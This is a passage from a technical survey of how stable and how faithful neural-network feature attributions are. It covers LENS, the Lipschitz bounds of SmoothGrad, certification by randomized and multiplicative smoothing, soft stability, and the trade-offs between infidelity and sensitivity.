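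At each training step, R2ET favors keeping the feature ranking from the previous step. It uses no outside information about which features should rank highest, so it may reinforce a small lead that a feature gained by chance early in training.

Chen and colleagues also retrained existing networks for at most 10 epochs, using the original ranking as the target and stopping if the top features changed too much. With gaps only, the overlap under attack reached 100% on Adult and Bank and 97.8% on COMPAS. This suggests that training can separate the top features more clearly while mostly keeping the same ones. However, they applied this check only to retraining, and most of the results come from networks trained from scratch.

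Removing features gives some indirect evidence of how much the networks changed. On MNIST, removing the top 37% of features was enough to change an ordinary network's prediction, compared with 18% for R2ET and 23% for the Hessian penalty alone. The R2ET network seems to depend on fewer pixels, though most of this change may come from the lower curvature. On Adult, the share rose from 24% for the ordinary network to 32% for R2ET, but fell to 13% when only the gaps were used.

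If two features matter about equally, showing both may serve a reader better. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) proposes an "inflated top-k" list, which always includes the top k items and adds others when the scores are nearly tied. If two sets of scores are less than ε apart, their lists share at least k items. No other method with this guarantee returns exactly k items more often.

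This approach could turn a Lipschitz constraint into a guarantee about the list the reader sees. If the explanation map has a Lipschitz constant of 20 and the input moves by at most 0.1, the scores move by at most 2, so the guarantee holds for any ε above 2. The model stays the same, but the list may become too long to be useful when many scores are close.

### Shifts to neighbouring pixels

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that top-k overlap makes harmless shifts to neighbouring pixels look like serious instability. Their alternative, LENS, draws a square window around each top pixel in one attribution and counts a pixel in the other as a match if it falls inside any window. A 3 by 3 window allows a shift of one pixel, and a 5 by 5 window allows two.

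In one photograph of a flower, only 14% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 after an attack. Using 5 by 5 windows to define which pixels are near each other, 40% of the new top pixels were near an old one, and 62% of the old ones were near a new one.

The main results also depend on the direction of comparison. For Integrated Gradients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Ghorbani and colleagues' attack reduced the ordinary overlap to around 40%. With 3 by 3 windows, more than 90% of the old top pixels had a new one nearby. But on MNIST only 62% of the new top pixels were near an old one, so the attack had also highlighted pixels elsewhere.

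On ImageNet, LENS distinguishes random noise from deliberate attacks. Under random noise, 31% of the top pixels stayed the same, but 85% of the top pixels after the noise were within a 7 by 7 window around an original one. Under the attack on the top pixels, these figures were 5% and 28%. Much of the instability under noise was therefore local, while the attack moved most of the top pixels outside these windows.

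Larger windows also produce more matches by chance. Two random sets of 100 pixels from an MNIST image overlap by about 13%, but with 3 by 3 windows the expected score is about 70%, which makes a score of 90% less impressive.

This problem is worse for a second proposal by Kamath and colleagues, which chooses top pixels that are spread out instead of clustered. Combined with 5 by 5 windows, it raised the score for the flower from 14% to 95%. But 1,000 such windows have a combined area of 25,000 pixels, and the image has only 16,384. If the windows cover most of the image, almost any attribution will score highly.

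Kamath and colleagues also compared ordinary and adversarial training on ImageNet under random noise.

| Attribution | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, adversarial | LENS, ordinary | LENS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |

They conclude that adversarial training makes attributions more stable on small datasets but that this advantage disappears on large ones. DeepLIFT is an exception. For the other two methods, adversarial training looks clearly worse when measured by ordinary overlap but makes little difference when measured by LENS.

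In a survey about the flower images, 70% of the answers agreed with LENS rather than with top-k overlap. However, these include answers from people who thought the two heatmaps looked different but found both relevant to the image, and from people who preferred the perturbed one. So the survey doesn't show that 70% saw no important change.

The objection applies only to data in which neighbouring features have similar meanings. In a loan application, replacing "debts" with "age" is never a small shift, so R2ET's tabular results are unaffected. Its image results are measured with ordinary overlap and might look different under LENS.

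Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that these tests also don't separate the attribution method's instability from the network's. As Agarwal and colleagues had pointed out, the network may treat two similar-looking images differently. In one example, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the copies. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues therefore use a generative network to create nearby inputs with similar logits, and compare explanations only for those. But their score is the average Euclidean distance between attributions, so in the loan example it would still rate A as more stable than B.

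## Averaging explanations over noise, and the guarantees this gives

Averaging an explanation over many noisy copies of the input gives it a known Lipschitz constant, even if the network's gradient is discontinuous. Because averaging treats the explanation method as a black box, it needs no retraining and works for large networks, where interval bounds become too loose.

### Why the average changes slowly

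Let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature, and let φ̄(x) be the average of the explanation φ(x + z) over z. If φ is the gradient, φ̄ is SmoothGrad. For two nearby inputs, the distributions of noisy copies overlap almost completely, so both averages combine the same explanations with slightly different weights. Suppose the length of φ never exceeds M.

1. When the input moves in a direction u of length 1, the weight of each noisy copy changes at a relative rate of (z·u)/σ². The average explanation therefore changes at a rate equal to the average of φ(x + z)·(z·u)/σ². This is Stein's lemma, which *GREAT Score* (2023) applies to classifiers.
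2. The length of that rate is at most M/σ² times the average of |z·u|.
3. The number z·u is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the average of |z·u| is σ·√(2/π).

The Lipschitz constant of φ̄ is therefore at most

M·√(2/π)/σ.

For M = 1 and σ = 0.25, the bound is 0.798/0.25, or about 3.2. Two inputs 0.01 apart then have average explanations at most 0.032 apart. The number of features doesn't appear in the bound.

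No smaller constant works in general. For |x|, the plain gradients at −0.01 and 0.01 differ by 2. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.25 reduces the difference to 0.064, which is still 3.2 times the distance between the inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a smaller constant, M/(2σ), for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME. The example contradicts this constant, which would be 2 here. The paper's proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which gives M/σ, so the published constant is probably missing a factor of two.

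The bound can be tightened in two ways. First, M can be the radius of any ball that contains all the explanations, because subtracting the same vector from every explanation doesn't change how fast the average moves. A single score between 0 and 1 lies within ½ of the midpoint, so this halves the constant. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) obtains the same improvement for classifiers. Second, the constant is lower still if the original function is already Lipschitz, as the same paper shows. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) explains that the worst case for the general bound is a function that jumps, which a Lipschitz function can't do. For a score between −1 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant of 4, averaging with σ = 0.25 gives a constant of at most 2.7, compared with 3.2 from the general bound.

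### What the bound requires in practice

For gradient attributions, M is the network's Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz network has M = 1, so averaging bounds the curvature, which the Lipschitz constraint alone does not. This holds even with ReLU or GroupSort2 activations. For an ordinary network, M may be unknown or very large. One solution is to scale every explanation to length 1 before averaging, but a nearly zero gradient then counts as much as a large one.

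The bound is informative only for inputs less than about 2.5σ apart, or 0.63 for σ = 0.25, because two averages can never differ by more than 2M. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with this σ has a typical length of 97, about 150 times the 0.63 limit. The average therefore describes the network's behaviour on images far from the input being explained, which is one reason SmoothGrad can lose faithfulness.

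The bound also covers only the exact average, which software estimates from a limited number of noisy copies. With N copies, the typical error can be as large as M/√N. For 50 copies and M = 1, this is 0.14, so separate estimates for two inputs 0.01 apart can easily differ by 0.2, even though the exact averages differ by at most 0.032. Reducing the typical difference caused by sampling to 0.032 could take about 2,000 copies. Reusing the same noise for both inputs removes this random difference, but the estimate can then jump whenever one of the 50 explanations jumps. For |x|, each jump is 0.04.

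### Certificates for individual pixels

Earlier certificates based on smoothing, such as Levine, Singla and Feizi's 2019 lower bound on top-k overlap, gave one number for the whole image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately.

1. They add Gaussian noise to the image, compute its attribution, and label the top K% of pixels important and the rest unimportant. They repeat this 100 times.
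2. For each pixel, they test whether the probability of one of the two labels exceeds a threshold τ.
3. If it does, they certify that label. Otherwise they abstain.

A certified label holds for any change to the image shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share τ of the distribution below it. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.67 and R is 0.10.

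The formula follows from another Lipschitz bound. Let p be the probability that a pixel is labelled important in a noisy copy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, no matter how irregular the original method is. For the majority label to change, p must fall to ½, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. If Φ⁻¹(p) starts above 0.67, the image has to move at least 0.67σ before the label can change.

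Anani and colleagues state that the certified label stays the same within this radius, but their argument proves this only for the majority label. If p is 0.76, a move of 0.05 can reduce it to 0.65. The pixel is still important more often than not, but it no longer passes the threshold of 0.75, so the method would abstain. A certified pixel can therefore disappear from the map, though it can't switch from important to unimportant.

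The test must also allow for sampling error, with the error probability set to 0.001. At that level, a standard one-sided test for a single pixel needs at least 89 of the 100 copies to agree to conclude that p exceeds 0.75. A guarantee for all 50,176 pixels at once requires even more agreement.

A radius of 0.10 is very small for an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over the image alters each colour value by less than a tenth of a grey level. The random control used by Ghorbani and colleagues changes every value by 8 grey levels, which moves the image about 120 times as far.

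Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that two of the classifiers had labelled with high confidence. For attributions computed at the input layer, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had almost none. RISE and occlusion both remove parts of the image, but RISE did much better at the input layer, which Anani and colleagues attribute to its random masks.

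All the methods had more certified pixels when computed at the network's last spatial layer, which gives a coarser map. At that layer, plain gradients had some of the highest certification rates on ResNet-18, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To detect such cases, Anani and colleagues arranged four images of different classes in a square and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell in the image of the class being explained. Last-layer gradients did no better than chance. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation at the input layer were almost perfect when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important.

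The share of certified pixels can also be high for an uninformative attribution. If a method assigns random scores and K is 5, each pixel is unimportant in 95% of the noisy copies, so with enough copies the whole image receives certified labels. This can happen whenever K is below 25, because the probability of "unimportant" then exceeds 0.75 by chance. The comparison across all five classifiers used K = 30, which avoids the problem.

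### Smoothing and conformal calibration

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) defines a "competence envelope" as the set of operating conditions in which a model's predictions and explanations both pass their tests. For deep networks, it proposes smoothing the explanation map and then using conformal calibration to set a limit on how fast the smoothed map changes. This statistical method uses held-out examples to choose a limit that most new examples should satisfy.

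Suppose we have 99 held-out inputs and want a limit that holds 90% of the time. For each input, we sample some neighbours, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and record a high value of this ratio, such as the maximum. The limit is the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded values. A new input has at least a 90% chance of a value within this limit if it comes from the same distribution and we sample its neighbours in the same way.

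The smoothing bound holds for every pair of inputs, including those an attacker chooses, as long as the explanations are bounded and the average is exact. The conformal limit is statistical and needs no bound on the explanations, and it can be applied to the estimated average that the software computes. But up to 10% of new inputs may exceed it, and it covers only the kind of neighbours that were sampled. It doesn't apply to an attacker's input, because that input doesn't come from the calibration distribution.

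The experiments don't test this combination. Shakhovska and colleagues refer to a figure for a test on a deep network, but the figure shows how scarce data and wrong labels together affect prediction error. The stability measure they report, S, is the cosine distance between a model's overall attribution profile and a reference profile, so it measures how the model differs from a reference model, not how an explanation changes with the input.

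This affects one of their main conclusions, that explanation stability depends on the amount of training data but hardly at all on changes in the messages over time. They trained classifiers to predict which messages from Telegram channels would be widely forwarded. S was 0.33 with 300 training messages and 0.13 with 4,000, and it was the same for every month from January to May. But for these linear classifiers S depends only on the trained weights, so it couldn't have varied with the month of the test messages.

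The paper's central theorem concerns a different problem, that models can make the same predictions on test data but have different gradients. This happens, for example, when two linear models are identical except that one has a large weight on a feature that is always zero in the test data. No test of their predictions on that data can tell them apart, but if the feature later becomes active, the model with the large weight can fail badly. In a simulation, its accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 82% for the other model.

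A Lipschitz test would not detect this failure either, because both models are linear and their explanations are therefore perfectly stable. The theorem supports comparing a model's explanations with a trusted reference, as S does. But S might have missed a real attack. When Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in the training messages, the share of other messages that an attacker could get misclassified by adding the phrase rose from 28% to 88%. S rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which is still within their limit of 0.20.

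### When adding features changes the prediction

Some researchers use "stability" for a different property. They treat an explanation as a selection of features, such as the top 25% by SHAP score, and give the model only those features, setting the rest to zero. They call the explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when any of the other features are added back.

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example of an unstable explanation. A vision transformer classified a picture as a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP had selected, but adding one more patch changed the prediction to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

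This property concerns how the model responds to one selection, not how the selection changes with the input, so two nearly identical images could receive completely different selections that are both stable in this sense. An explanation that selects every feature is always stable, because there are no more features to add.

Checking the property directly is infeasible. If an explanation selects 16 of 64 patches, the other 48 can be added in 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Xue and colleagues therefore look for a radius r such that adding up to r features can't change the prediction. They obtain it by limiting the model's Lipschitz constant with respect to the feature mask, the list of ones and zeros that marks which features the model receives.

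### Multiplicative Smoothing

Multiplicative Smoothing runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the input and averages the class scores, which lie between 0 and 1. Each copy keeps any given feature with probability λ.

If we add one feature to the selection, the model's input changes only in the copies that keep this feature, which are a share λ of the total. In each of those copies, a class score can change by at most 1, so the average score changes by at most λ. Adding r features changes it by at most rλ. The smoothed model is therefore λ-Lipschitz in the number of features that change, for any original model.

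The leading class can lose up to λ per added feature and the runner-up can gain up to λ, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2λ. The certified radius is

r = (score gap)/(2λ).

With a score gap of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, the radius r is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4, so adding any two features can't change the prediction. The gap can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ).

| λ | Largest possible radius | Radius for a gap of 0.6 | Features certified | Selected patches visible, out of 16 |
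|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 |

As the last column shows, with λ = 1/8 the model has to recognise the object from two of the 16 selected patches on average. The gap will usually be smaller than with a larger λ, which offsets some of the gain in radius.

Gaussian noise doesn't work well for this purpose because adding it to the mask turns a zero into a small non-zero number, so the model receives part of a feature that the explanation left out.

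This average can be computed exactly, unlike the Gaussian average. The proof doesn't require the features to be dropped independently, so Xue and colleagues generate all the masks from a single random number. Each feature has a fixed position on a circle with 64 steps. They rotate the circle by a random number of steps and keep the features that land in the first fraction λ of the circle. Each feature then has probability λ of being kept, but only 64 masks are possible, so running the model on all of them gives the exact average.

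They fine-tuned a vision transformer, a ResNet-50 and the language model RoBERTa on masked inputs for each value of λ. The guarantee doesn't require this retraining, but a model that has never seen heavily masked inputs would probably classify them poorly. Accuracy still fell as λ decreased, with the largest drop for the ResNet.

An accompanying post on the research group's blog, DebugML, gives results for 2,000 ImageNet images with the vision transformer and SHAP. With λ = 1/8, about 20% of the images both kept their original class when the model saw only the selected features and had a certified radius of at least 1% of the image. But one patch is 1.6% of the image, so unless the group rounded the radii down to whole patches, some of these images may not have a guarantee for even one added patch.

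The certificates are also very conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that changed the prediction, the radius they found was often as large as half the image. The true radius lies between the certified radius and the one found by search.

### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure how often the prediction stays the same, which they call soft stability, instead of requiring that it never changes, which they call hard stability. Their stability rate is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged.

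To estimate the rate, they draw N of these additions at random and count how many preserve the prediction. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, N is 150. If 135 of the 150 additions preserve the prediction, the true rate is between 80% and 100% with 90% confidence. N doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of features, and the model needs no smoothing.

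A similar method applies to hard stability. If all of 22 random additions preserve the prediction, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of the possible additions change it. This guarantee still covers only most additions, while the one from Multiplicative Smoothing covers all of them.

The stability rate can be high even when adding one particular feature always changes the prediction. In Jin and colleagues' image experiments, the explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, which leaves 147. Suppose adding one of these always changes the prediction and no other addition does. For r = 2, only 147 of the 10,879 possible additions include that patch, so the stability rate is 98.6%, although the explanation isn't hard stable for even one added feature. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough against an attacker.

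One experiment compared five ways of selecting features, including random selection, on 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets. For images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and every method did better than random selection. For tweets, the differences were less clear.

They also report that their method gives stronger guarantees than Multiplicative Smoothing, but the comparison uses two different quantities. If 90% of the additions to an image preserve its prediction, the image contributes 0.9 to the average stability rate. For Multiplicative Smoothing, the image contributes zero unless the certificate guarantees that every addition preserves the prediction. The two methods also certify different models, since Multiplicative Smoothing's guarantee applies only to the smoothed model.

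### Mild smoothing

The sampling method doesn't need smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often made predictions more stable when features were added. Stability improved most for the two ResNets, and accuracy fell only a little. Accuracy fell more with λ = 0.25, which earlier work often used to obtain hard certificates. Mild smoothing therefore gives a better tradeoff between accuracy and stability, but only if a high stability rate is enough. With λ = 0.5, a hard certificate can cover at most one added feature, and only if the score gap is 1.

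To explain the improvement, they write the model's output as a sum of effects, one for each set of features. An effect appears only if every feature in its set is present. Random masking keeps each feature with probability λ, so it multiplies the effect of a single feature by λ, of a pair by λ² and of three by λ³. With λ = 0.5, these factors are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so smoothing weakens interactions more than individual effects.

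They use this to derive a lower bound on the stability rate. If the bound for the original model is 1 − Q/γ, where Q measures the effects of the added features and γ is the distance to the decision boundary, the bound for the smoothed model is 1 − λQ/γ. For example, with λ = 0.5, a bound of 60% rises to 80%.

The proof has a gap because Q leaves out interactions between an added feature and one the explanation already selected. Suppose the output is 1 only if features 1 and 2 are both present, and the explanation selects feature 1. Adding feature 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, but Q is zero, so the formula gives a stability rate of 100%. Including the missing interactions in Q fixes the bound and keeps the factor λ.

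The improvement also assumes that γ stays the same, but smoothing can shrink it. If the class depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the features, smoothing multiplies the sum and its distance from zero by λ, so the prediction and its stability don't change. Smoothing helps when it weakens the effects of added features more than it shrinks the distance to the decision boundary. This is most likely when those effects come mainly from interactions, which may be why the gain varied so much between networks.

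## Whether a stable explanation is a faithful one

An explainer that returns the same heatmap for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it passes every stability test, but the heatmap contains no information about the network. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to the local stability measure of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*.

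Laugel and colleagues also point out that a high ratio doesn't always mean the explainer is flawed. Two similar inputs can lie close to different parts of the decision boundary, and a correct explanation then has to change between them. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how faithful the explanation is, meaning how accurately it describes what the model computes.

### Competing measures of faithfulness

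Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution φ(x) as a prediction. If we subtract a change I from the input, the output should fall by φ(x)·I. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction,

average of (φ(x)·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²,

over a chosen distribution of changes I. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6. Subtracting 1 from x lowers the output by 5, while the gradient predicts a fall of 6, so the squared error is 1. Subtracting 0.1 lowers the output by 0.59 instead of the predicted 0.6, and the squared error is only 0.0001.

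Other measures test a subset of the features, such as the k with the highest scores. Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the model receives only this subset, so a lower value is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model receives all the other features instead, so a higher value is better.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, if a classifier gives the review "superb, not bad" a 95% probability of being positive, one explanation might select "superb" and the other "not".

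| Selected word | Probability with only this word | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 95% | 80% | 0 | 0.15 |
| not | 40% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

"Superb" is the better explanation when judged by sufficiency, and "not" is the better one when judged by comprehensiveness. Neither measure is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring faithfulness is incomplete, because a list of scores is not itself a definite claim. We can read the scores as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of a few that matter. We have to choose which claim to test based on the intended use.

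Even when infidelity is the only criterion, the best explanation depends on which changes to the input are considered. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient minimises infidelity for tiny changes to one feature at a time. If the changes set single features to zero, the best explanation is occlusion, and with a particular weighting of feature subsets it is the Shapley value (in both cases after multiplying each score by the feature's value). Several standard methods are therefore perfectly faithful by some version of the measure.

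### The error that a Lipschitz constraint can force

Suppose we take the plain gradient as the truth. Between two inputs a distance d apart, let the gradient change by K·d, and let the explanation change by at most L·d. To get from the gradient at the first input to the gradient at the second, we can go by way of the two explanations. By the triangle inequality,

K·d ≤ (error at the first input) + L·d + (error at the second input).

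The two errors add up to at least (K − L)·d, so at least one of them is (K − L)·d/2 or more.

For f(x) = sin(100x)/100, the gradients at 0 and 0.0314 are 1 and −1, so K is about 64 for this pair. If L is 10, the explanation can change by only 0.31 between the two inputs, so it must differ from the gradient by at least 0.84 at one of them. A constant explanation of 0 differs from the gradient by 1 at both.

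SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ multiplies this function's gradient by e^(−(100σ)²/2). With σ = 0.02, the reported gradient shrinks from 1 to about 0.14 at 0, and from −1 to about −0.14 at 0.0314. The explanation now changes about 8.6 times as fast as the input instead of 64 times, but, as the bound predicts, it is off by 0.86 at both inputs. No explanation that changes this little between the two inputs could have a smaller error at both.

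If the gradient jumps by 2 at a kink, as it does for |x| at zero, any continuous explanation must differ from the gradient by about 1 or more somewhere next to the kink, whatever its Lipschitz constant L.

Yeh and colleagues also use the triangle inequality in the other direction, to show that an explanation that changes much faster than the model's output must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. If the sine function's input increases by 0.1, the gradient at one input predicts that the output will fall by 0.1, and the gradient at the other predicts that it will rise by 0.1. But the output stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so it can't change by more than 0.02, and both predictions are off by at least 0.08.

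### Evidence that smoothing reduces faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, conclude that a model's robustness determines how stable its explanations are. A robust model's explanations are stable without any loss of faithfulness. For other models, averaging explanations over a neighbourhood of the input makes them more stable but can make them less faithful, which they prove for SmoothGrad. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network support the theory.

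Gradient attributions can be stable without losing faithfulness only if the model's gradient changes slowly, which robust predictions don't guarantee. In the extreme case of a linear model, the gradient is constant, so averaging it changes neither faithfulness nor stability.

*SAM* (2020) shows that as smoothing increased, the SmoothGrad heatmap for an ordinary ResNet's prediction came to resemble the heatmap of a different, adversarially robust ResNet, which had made a different prediction. Someone looking at the smoothed heatmap could easily conclude that the first network processes the image the way the second does. This is a comparison of individual heatmaps, though, and some resemblance is expected if both networks respond to the same object's outline.

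Two other papers reach similar conclusions by analysing how the network behaves near an input. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* uses a quadratic approximation to show a trade-off between a saliency map's accuracy and its stability, and links this trade-off to the curvature of the loss. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) observe that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. Methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother heatmaps by in effect explaining a simpler substitute for the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the resulting distortion as an "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods.

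### Faithful to how large a change?

Under the bound, any difference from the plain gradient is an error, but the plain gradient describes the network's response only to tiny changes in the input. A smoothed gradient can describe the response to larger changes more faithfully.

SmoothGrad has the lowest possible infidelity when the input changes I are Gaussian and its noise has the same standard deviation σ. In this case, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the average of I·(f(x) − f(x − I))/σ². By Stein's lemma, this equals the average gradient under the same noise, which is what SmoothGrad computes. The table shows the typical error (the square root of infidelity) for the sine function at 0, in thousandths.

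| Reported gradient | Error for changes of about 0.001 | Error for changes of about 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain) | 0.006 | 18.5 |
| 0.14 (smoothed) | 0.86 | 6.5 |
| 0 (constant) | 1.00 | 7.1 |

For small changes to the input, the plain gradient is almost exact and the smoothed gradient is nearly useless. For changes of about 0.02, smoothing cuts the error by almost two thirds, but a constant explanation does nearly as well as the smoothed gradient because no straight line fits a wave over that distance. A lower infidelity than the plain gradient's is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is informative.

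Yeh and colleagues give an example in which smoothing helps more. Their function of two features, a and b, rises in steps. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b seems irrelevant, but raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. The average gradient over a large area is about (0.5, 0.5), which predicts this rise of 2. But if we raise b by only 0.05, the output stays at 16, as the plain gradient predicts.

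Someone who wants to know how a model behaves around an input, and not just at it, may prefer the gradient averaged over nearby points. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* makes this case for SmoothGrad. If the gradient fluctuates sharply at small scales, its value at any one point is less informative than that average. This is a good reason to use SmoothGrad, but the software should then label the result as an average and state the size of the noise.

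SmoothGrad is also the exact gradient of a different model, one that averages the original model's outputs over the same noise. For the sine function, the averaged model is 0.14·sin(100x)/100, and its gradient at 0 is 0.14. So the explanation is correct if the averaged model also makes the predictions, but both must use the same kind of average. SmoothGrad applied to a logit explains the average logit, while many smoothed classifiers choose the class that the original model predicts most often across noisy copies of the input.

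### When smoothing improved both measures

Yeh and colleagues argue that moderate smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together. They prove that the smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most

C₂/(1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the original explanations nearby. C₁ is small if the model responds to changes in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, compared with how wrong the neighbours' explanations are for x. C₂ is the share of the neighbours' squared error that remains after averaging, which is small if their errors cancel. With C₁ = 0.04 and C₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.83, so smoothing helps. With C₁ = 0.16, it is 2.5 and guarantees no improvement.

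Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 0.71, but the denominator is zero at C₁ = 0.25 and negative above that, so the bound is meaningful only below 0.25. The bound also compares the smoothed explanation with the average explanation near x, and the unsmoothed explanation at x could be better than that average.

The test used 50 images per dataset and averaged explanations over 200 copies of each image, with each pixel moved by up to 0.2. The table gives the max-sensitivity, estimated from 50 random neighbours, and the infidelity for removing square patches. The gradients are multiplied by the input. Infidelity depends on the scale of the outputs, so only values in the same row are comparable.

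| Data and method | Sensitivity, plain | Sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
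| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Smoothing never made either measure worse, but outside MNIST the improvements in infidelity were mostly small. The test also favoured smoothing in two ways. It removed patches, which is a large change that the plain gradient isn't meant to describe. Yeh and colleagues also multiplied each explanation by the constant that gave it the lowest infidelity. In the sine example, this would make the reported gradients of 1 and 0.14 equally good, so the test doesn't penalise any overall shrinkage that smoothing causes.

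An explanation optimised for low infidelity scored much better than smoothing, with an infidelity of 0.46 on MNIST and 0.04 on ImageNet. It was the most stable explanation in the comparison on MNIST but the least stable on ImageNet, where its sensitivity was 1.33, so the relationship between fidelity and stability varied even within one set of experiments.

More smoothing can make explanations more stable but less faithful. As the smoothing noise increased from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, the explanations kept getting more stable, but their infidelity first fell and then rose.

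They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs. One relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which part each classifier used. Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy was 47% with the plain gradient and 50% with the smoothed one, a difference of one answer in 32. Guessing would also give 50%. With an explanation optimised for this question, they were right 88% of the time.

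Finally, they replaced the last layer of an ImageNet network with random weights, which should change a faithful explanation. The gradient heatmaps from before and after the replacement had a correlation of 0.17 without smoothing and 0.10 with it. For heatmaps of absolute values, which many tools display, the correlation was 0.57 without smoothing and 0.62 with it.

### Training the model instead

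A low-curvature model avoids this conflict. If the norm of the Hessian never exceeds K, the gradient predicts the effect of an input change I with an error of at most K·‖I‖²/2. For a change of norm 0.02, this is 0.02 when K is 100 and 0.0002 when K is 1. Yeh and colleagues derive a similar bound. Lowering the curvature therefore makes the gradient both more stable and accurate over a larger area, and Subhash and colleagues cite adversarial training as a way to improve both properties.

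In Yeh and colleagues' test on MNIST, the gradient's infidelity was 2.42 for an ordinary network and 0.36 for an adversarially trained one. SmoothGrad then lowered it only to 0.35. Some of the first drop may come from smaller outputs, since halving a network's outputs divides infidelity by four. The reported sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21, but 2.32 can't be right if they scaled the explanations to length 1 as described, because two such explanations can differ by at most 2.

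*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) presents REGEX, a method that makes text classifiers more robust by training them with a gradient penalty and a penalty on changes in the prediction under small, deliberately chosen changes to the word representations. It also trains the network's attention to match an attribution. On movie reviews, most of the benefit came from the robustness training. DeepLift's sufficiency score (rescaled so that higher is better) was 0.71 with the full method, 0.64 without the attention training and 0.42 without the robustness training. The corresponding comprehensiveness scores were 0.52, 0.44 and 0.17.

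Their results for Amazon reviews of musical instruments are less clear. The table compares ordinary training with REGEX and includes words selected at random.

| Selection of words | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, REGEX | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Attention scaled by its gradient | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
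| DeepLift | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
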